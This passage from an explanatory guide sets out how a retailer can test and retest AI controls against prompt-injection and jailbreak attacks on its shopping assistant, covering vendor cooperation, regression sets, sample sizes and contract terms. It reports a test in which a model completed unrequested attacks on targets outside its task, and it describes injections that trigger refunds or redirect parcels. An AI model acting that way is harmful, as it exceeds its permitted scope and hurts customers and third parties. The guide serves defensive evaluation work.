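| Guided demonstration | The retailer's staff choose the messages. | The vendor chooses them but uses the retailer's application. |
| Buyer testing | The retailer may run any attack on its own test copy. | The vendor limits the kinds or number of attacks. |
| Hidden cases | The vendor sees no test cases before the run. | The vendor sees some of them. |
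| Fault injection | The tester may delay or cut off every service that the control needs. | The vendor simulates the faults while the tester watches. |
| Full logs | The tester gets every decision with its score, rule and version. | The tester gets the decisions only. |
| Publication of bad results | The tester may publish all the rates, and the vendor may comment. | The vendor may delay publication until a fixed date. |
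| Repair and retest | The vendor fixes failures and lets the tester repeat the failed cases. | The vendor fixes failures but checks the repairs itself. |

NSS Labs uses hidden test cases, which are useful for telling vendors apart. A vendor that accepts open cases but refuses hidden ones may be confident only in its ability to prepare for cases it has seen.

An NSS Labs test of seven enterprise firewalls found that attackers could disguise their traffic to get past products from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* reports that both companies quickly released updates. Palo Alto Networks left one test but repaired its product after another, which is a good reason to score a vendor on each request rather than label the whole company willing or unwilling.

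The total can mislead because vendors can reach the same score by agreeing to different requests. A vendor that agrees fully to the first five requests and refuses the last two gets ten points, as does one that gets a single point each for the demonstration, buyer testing, fault injection and logs, and full points for the rest. The second vendor's ten points are better evidence because it has accepted that its failures may become public. The retailer should use the sheet to decide which vendors to test first and what to negotiate, but should not include the points in the detection rate.

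#### Telling a sound refusal from an evasive one

When a vendor refuses a request, the retailer can offer to remove the obstacle and then see whether the vendor agrees.

| Vendor's reason | The retailer's question | Sound answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks would disturb other customers. | Can the tester use a separate copy? | The vendor sets one up by an agreed date. | The vendor offers only another demonstration. |
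| The logs contain trade secrets. | Can one tester read them in confidence? | The vendor agrees and marks the secret parts. | The vendor won't show them to anyone. |
| The product isn't ready. | When will it be, and who uses it now? | The vendor gives a date and has no paying customers yet. | Customers already rely on it. |
| The test takes too much staff time. | What if the tester does the set-up and the retailer pays? | The vendor agrees. | The vendor finds a new reason. |
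| The test is unfair. | Which cases are wrong, and what should replace them? | The vendor names the cases and suggests others. | The vendor objects to every outside test. |
| Publication would help attackers. | Can the tester publish the rates and keep the attacks secret? | The vendor agrees. | The vendor wants the rates kept secret too. |

The earlier figures suggest how much this second question can help. With a costly test, 60 of the 100 good vendors and 70 of the 100 bad ones refused. Suppose the retailer then offers to pay, and 40 of those 60 good vendors accept but only seven of the 70 bad ones do. Twenty good vendors and 63 bad ones still refuse, so the chance that a refusing vendor is good falls from 46% to 24%.

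A small vendor may give a sound answer and still be unable to take part, for instance because it has only three engineers. The retailer can then buy the product and test it without the vendor's help, or leave it out for lack of evidence, without accusing the vendor of hiding anything.

### Pledges by model developers

Companies that develop AI models also decide how much outsiders may test, and several made promises in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's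 board. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Signing reveals little about any one of the six companies. When good and bad developers all sign, the retailer has no reason to change its estimate of any of them. The promises will become more informative when companies have to do things a careless developer would avoid, such as giving evaluators access to unreleased models or letting them publish without permission.

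Little of that was visible by early October. No company seems to have named its auditor under the accord or published findings from an embedded evaluator. A few weeks is a short time to arrange such access, so the delay isn't yet evidence of bad faith. Gizmodo reported that President Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but it isn't clear what he will require of the auditors.

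Some developers already allow demanding tests. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI allowed this test and the unflattering result became public, but the model's release had begun on 3 September, so the first customers had to decide without that result.

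The retailer can make the same requests of a model developer as of a control vendor, especially those about logs, bad results and retests. It should also ask which version the evaluators saw and whether their findings can delay a release. An evaluator who works inside a company for a year but isn't allowed to publish anything gives the retailer no more evidence than a vendor's demonstration.

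## Repeating the test after changes

A test result describes one version of the control in one version of the application, and both soon change. The vendor resumes updating its product once the test ends, and model developers release new versions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, gained an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update to both models. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may differ from those published at launch because it may since have tested later versions.

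### Which results expire

When the vendor updates the control, the tester has to repeat every test of the control's decisions, on attacks, legitimate requests and prepared replies. The tester also has to measure delay again, because a larger classifier may be slower. The results with the control off remain valid, as does the finding that the refund system refuses a forged request for $500.

A change of threshold takes less work to check. If the log holds a score for every text, the tester can calculate the new misses and false alarms for the control alone without resending any texts. Results from adaptive attacks no longer apply, though, because the attacker would have responded to different decisions.

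**The retailer replaces the model.** GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Replacing the model could therefore make an application much safer or much less safe, even if the control stays the same. In the retailer's first run, 30 refund attacks got past the control and six ended in a refund. If the model had obeyed every instruction, all 30 could have ended in refunds, and the control's miss rate would still have been 5%.

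When the application switches to a new model, the tester reruns the attacks on the whole application, with the control on and off. The tester also repeats the tests for runaway loops, and repeats the output tests and the ordinary requests because the new model's replies will be worded differently. The control's own results on messages and articles remain valid unless the control uses the same model to make its decisions.

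**The application gains a tool or a source of documents.** Earlier results still hold for the old routes if nothing else has changed, but the tester needs to try both attacks and legitimate requests on the new route. A new tool can also increase the harm from attacks that the control already misses. If the assistant can now change delivery addresses, an injection that used to produce only a rude reply might redirect a parcel. The tester should therefore adapt every attack that previously got past the control to target the new tool, and check the tool's limits directly.

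**When new attacks appear**, the old counts remain correct for the old attacks but no longer describe what attackers send. The tester adds the new kind of attack and leaves the fault and governance tests unchanged.

### A regression set and a fresh set

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that the tester reruns after each change to check whether old faults have returned. The retailer's set contains 100 attacks that succeeded in earlier tests and 50 legitimate requests that the control wrongly interrupted. Old faults do return, and NSS Labs describes firewalls' resistance to disguised traffic as cyclical. It suspects that later engineers neglect this resistance or that complex new features break it. If an attack that the vendor had blocked works again, the tester doesn't need a large sample to prove there is a fault.

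The set stops being a useful measure of detection once the vendor has used it to change the control. Suppose a control misses 10% of new attacks, and the vendor writes a separate rule for each of the 100 attacks in the set. The control now stops all 100 but still misses 10% of new attacks.

A control's score can rise on a retest even if the vendor changes nothing. For example, if a control misses a random 5% of attacks on each run and the tester resends 100 that it missed, the control will stop about 95 of them. The tester selected those attacks only because the control had missed them before, so the next result will usually look better.

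The same bias affects comparisons between models. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts, and it acknowledges that older models do badly partly because the prompts were designed to break them. To check that Astra's better score wasn't just due to training on similar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also combined regression tests with new rounds of automated attacks. This is a developer's account of its own product, but using both kinds of test is sensible for anyone.

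The retailer therefore needs a fresh set in every round, with new base attacks in the same mix of goals, forms and entry points. Antivirus testers already work this way. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports a test that used 400 attacks collected during its four months. If the control runs in the vendor's cloud, a set is no longer fresh after one use. After the round, the attacks that worked go into the regression set.

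If blocking falls from 95% to 90% in a retest with new attacks, the control may have got worse or the new attacks may be harder. The tester can distinguish between these explanations by running the new attacks on both the old and new versions, provided that the vendor keeps the old one available. OpenAI likewise lists earlier models beside Astra in its tables, and warns readers against comparing scores across system cards because its data and graders change.

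### How many attacks each round needs

Suppose the retailer wants to know if blocking has fallen from 95% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alert when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (80% power). For blocking rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attacks needed in each round is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

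This gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 cases, which have to be independent. If the tester wrote 86 base attacks in five forms each, the 430 cases might provide only as much information as 143 independent ones, using the correlation assumed earlier. It is better to write 430 base attacks and use each in one form.

Smaller falls in the block rate take far more attacks to detect. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of misses, but detecting it takes about 2,300 attacks in each round. Running the same attacks on both versions reduces the number needed. If 6% of attacks change from blocked to missed and 1% change the other way, about 220 attacks are enough to detect the five-point fall.

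Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends that developers publish attack success rates by type of attack with every model release, and hold back a release that does worse on the three leading attack procedures. An average can hide a serious decline against one type. But the retailer would need 430 attacks of each type to detect a five-point fall against each. Three separate comparisons at the 5% level would also raise the chance of at least one false alert to about 14%.

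#### What a monthly check of 50 can detect

A check of 50 new attacks a month is cheap enough to run all year. If the control normally stops 95%, it should miss two or three. The retailer could set an alert at six misses, which gives these chances:

| True blocking rate | Average misses in 50 | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 2.5 | 4% |
| 90% | 5 | 38% |
| 85% | 7.5 | 78% |
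| 80% | 10 | 95% |

The check will probably catch a collapse in blocking, but in any one month it will usually miss a fall to 90%. If blocking stays at 90%, the chance of at least one alert within three months is 77%. Even if nothing changes for a year, the chance of at least one false alert is 37%. An alert should therefore lead to a round of 430 attacks before any complaint to the vendor.

If the control always gives the same text the same score, the retailer can send it 50 fixed texts every day and compare the scores. Any change in a score shows that the vendor has altered the classifier, even if all 50 decisions stay the same. It doesn't show whether detection has improved or got worse.

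### The retailer's schedule

The retailer's staff can automate the daily and monthly checks. The outside tester does the rest.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every day | The smoke test and the 50 fixed texts |
| Every month | 50 new attacks |
| The vendor makes a major update to the control | The regression set, 430 new attacks (220 if the old version is available), the output tests, 5,000 ordinary requests and the delay test |
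| The retailer changes the model | The regression set and 430 new attacks with the control on and off, the output tests, 5,000 ordinary requests and the loop tests |
| The assistant gains a tool or a source of documents | New attacks and legitimate requests for that route, and all past misses aimed at the new tool |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | 50 versions adapted to the shop, within a week |
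| An attack succeeds on the live website | The same attack and 20 variations, before and after the repair |
| Every year | The whole plan, including the adaptive, fault and governance tests |

Some vendors may change their rules several times a week, too often for anyone to write 430 new attacks for each change. The retailer can run only the regression set for minor updates and order a full round every three months or when the scores on the fixed texts shift noticeably.

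Between tests, the retailer should also watch the share of checks that don't finish, the number of blocks per 1,000 requests, and the refunds the assistant pays. These figures are hard to interpret. For example, a fall in blocks could mean that attackers have lost interest or that the control has stopped recognising them.

NSS Labs calls for continuous validation, but it also sells it through Minion, a service launched in August 2025 that repeatedly tests customers' security products remotely. A retailer whose assistant can only answer questions about opening hours could reasonably test less often than NSS Labs recommends.

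### Repair and retest in practice

The best-documented repairs are to conventional firewalls. After NSS Labs published its firewall test on 5 November 2025, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks asked for a retest of their repaired products. *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) gives the new scores, which were published 20 days after the first.

| Product | Resistance to disguised exploits | Overall security score |
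|---|---|---|
| Fortinet FortiGate-200G | 60%, then 100% | 79.24%, then 99.24% |
| Palo Alto Networks PA-1410 | 0%, then 100% | 46.37%, then 96.07% |

Publishing bad results evidently got these faults fixed quickly. But NSS Labs used the same attacks in both rounds, so the second round could show only that the repairs worked on disguises NSS Labs already had. The first test used 5,752 disguises in 53 categories, a much broader set than a typical regression set. Still, Fortinet had missed only one variant, so a narrow repair could have raised its score to 100%.

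The overall scores may show why a retest should cover more than the failed cases. Fortinet gained 40 points for resisting disguises and exactly 20 points overall, so that category appears to count for half of the total. If so, Palo Alto Networks' 100-point gain in the same category should have raised its total to 96.37%. It reached 96.07%, so the new version may have done slightly worse on something else. However, the difference is tiny, and the scoring formula may be more complicated than this.

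Customers also had to get the repaired version. Fortinet's repair was an update to its attack signatures that customers could install. Palo Alto Networks submitted software that was not yet generally available, which NSS Labs allows if the release is due within 90 days. Until customers installed that version, their firewalls still had the fault, even though the published score no longer reflected it.

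Repairs to AI controls are likely to be less complete than repairs to firewalls. A firewall vendor can stop a whole class of disguised attacks by correcting how its product reassembles network traffic. With an AI control, an attacker can always reword a sentence, and the new wording may get past a rule written for the original.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 case in which an outside tester found a fault in an AI control, the vendor repaired it and the same tester confirmed the repair. The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 came close, but the institute could not verify the repaired safeguards. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every confirmed high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside experts. That is a good regression result, but it doesn't show whether the institute could have found another universal jailbreak.

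### Contract terms for later tests

The retailer should negotiate the later tests before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. NSS Labs advises buyers to secure the right to periodic attacks by skilled testers, continuous automated attempts to bypass the control, and trials of policy changes on live traffic. It also wants vendors to commit to deadlines for checking new model versions and to temporary protection until those checks are done. Vendors' own staff contributed to this advice, so vendors would find it hard to dismiss as an outside view, but their involvement doesn't commit any vendor to these terms.

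The periods below are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What the retailer asks for | The vendor's reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | The retailer or its tester may attack a separate copy at any time and publish the rates. | The vendor may cap the traffic, require notice of load tests, and have 30 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes its details. |
| Notice of changes | The vendor announces major updates 14 days ahead and keeps the old version available for 30 days afterwards. | The vendor may release urgent repairs at once and give notice the same day. |
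| Detailed logs | The retailer receives every decision with its score, rule and version. | The vendor may keep the classifier's design secret and restrict who reads sensitive details. |
| New model versions | The vendor supplies detection and false-alarm figures for each new version within 30 days. | The period starts when the model's developer gives the vendor access. |
| Behaviour in between | The vendor states in writing what the control does with a model it hasn't checked. | The vendor doesn't have to guarantee a detection rate for that model. |
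| Repair and retest | The vendor repairs serious misses within 14 days and supports one retest free of charge. | The vendor may dispute a finding and charge for retests caused by the retailer's own mistakes. |

Fourteen days' notice is of little use unless the retailer can test the update before it takes effect. SecureIQLab checks whether products allow staged rollout, in which a policy change reaches only part of the traffic at first. The retailer could detect a rise in interruptions from 1% to 1.1% in about two days if half of its 200,000 daily requests ran under each policy. It would learn almost nothing about missed attacks, because attacks are rare and nobody knows which ones got through. A looser policy would also expose real customers. For such a change, the retailer can run the new policy in the background, where it logs what it would have decided while the old policy still controls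 the traffic.

The wording needs to be clearest about the gap between model versions, because the model's developer may withdraw the old version before the control's vendor has checked the new one. A promise to check the new version "as soon as practicable" doesn't protect anyone in the meantime. The retailer can have staff handle refunds and leave sellers' articles out of the assistant's answers until its own tests on the new model have passed.
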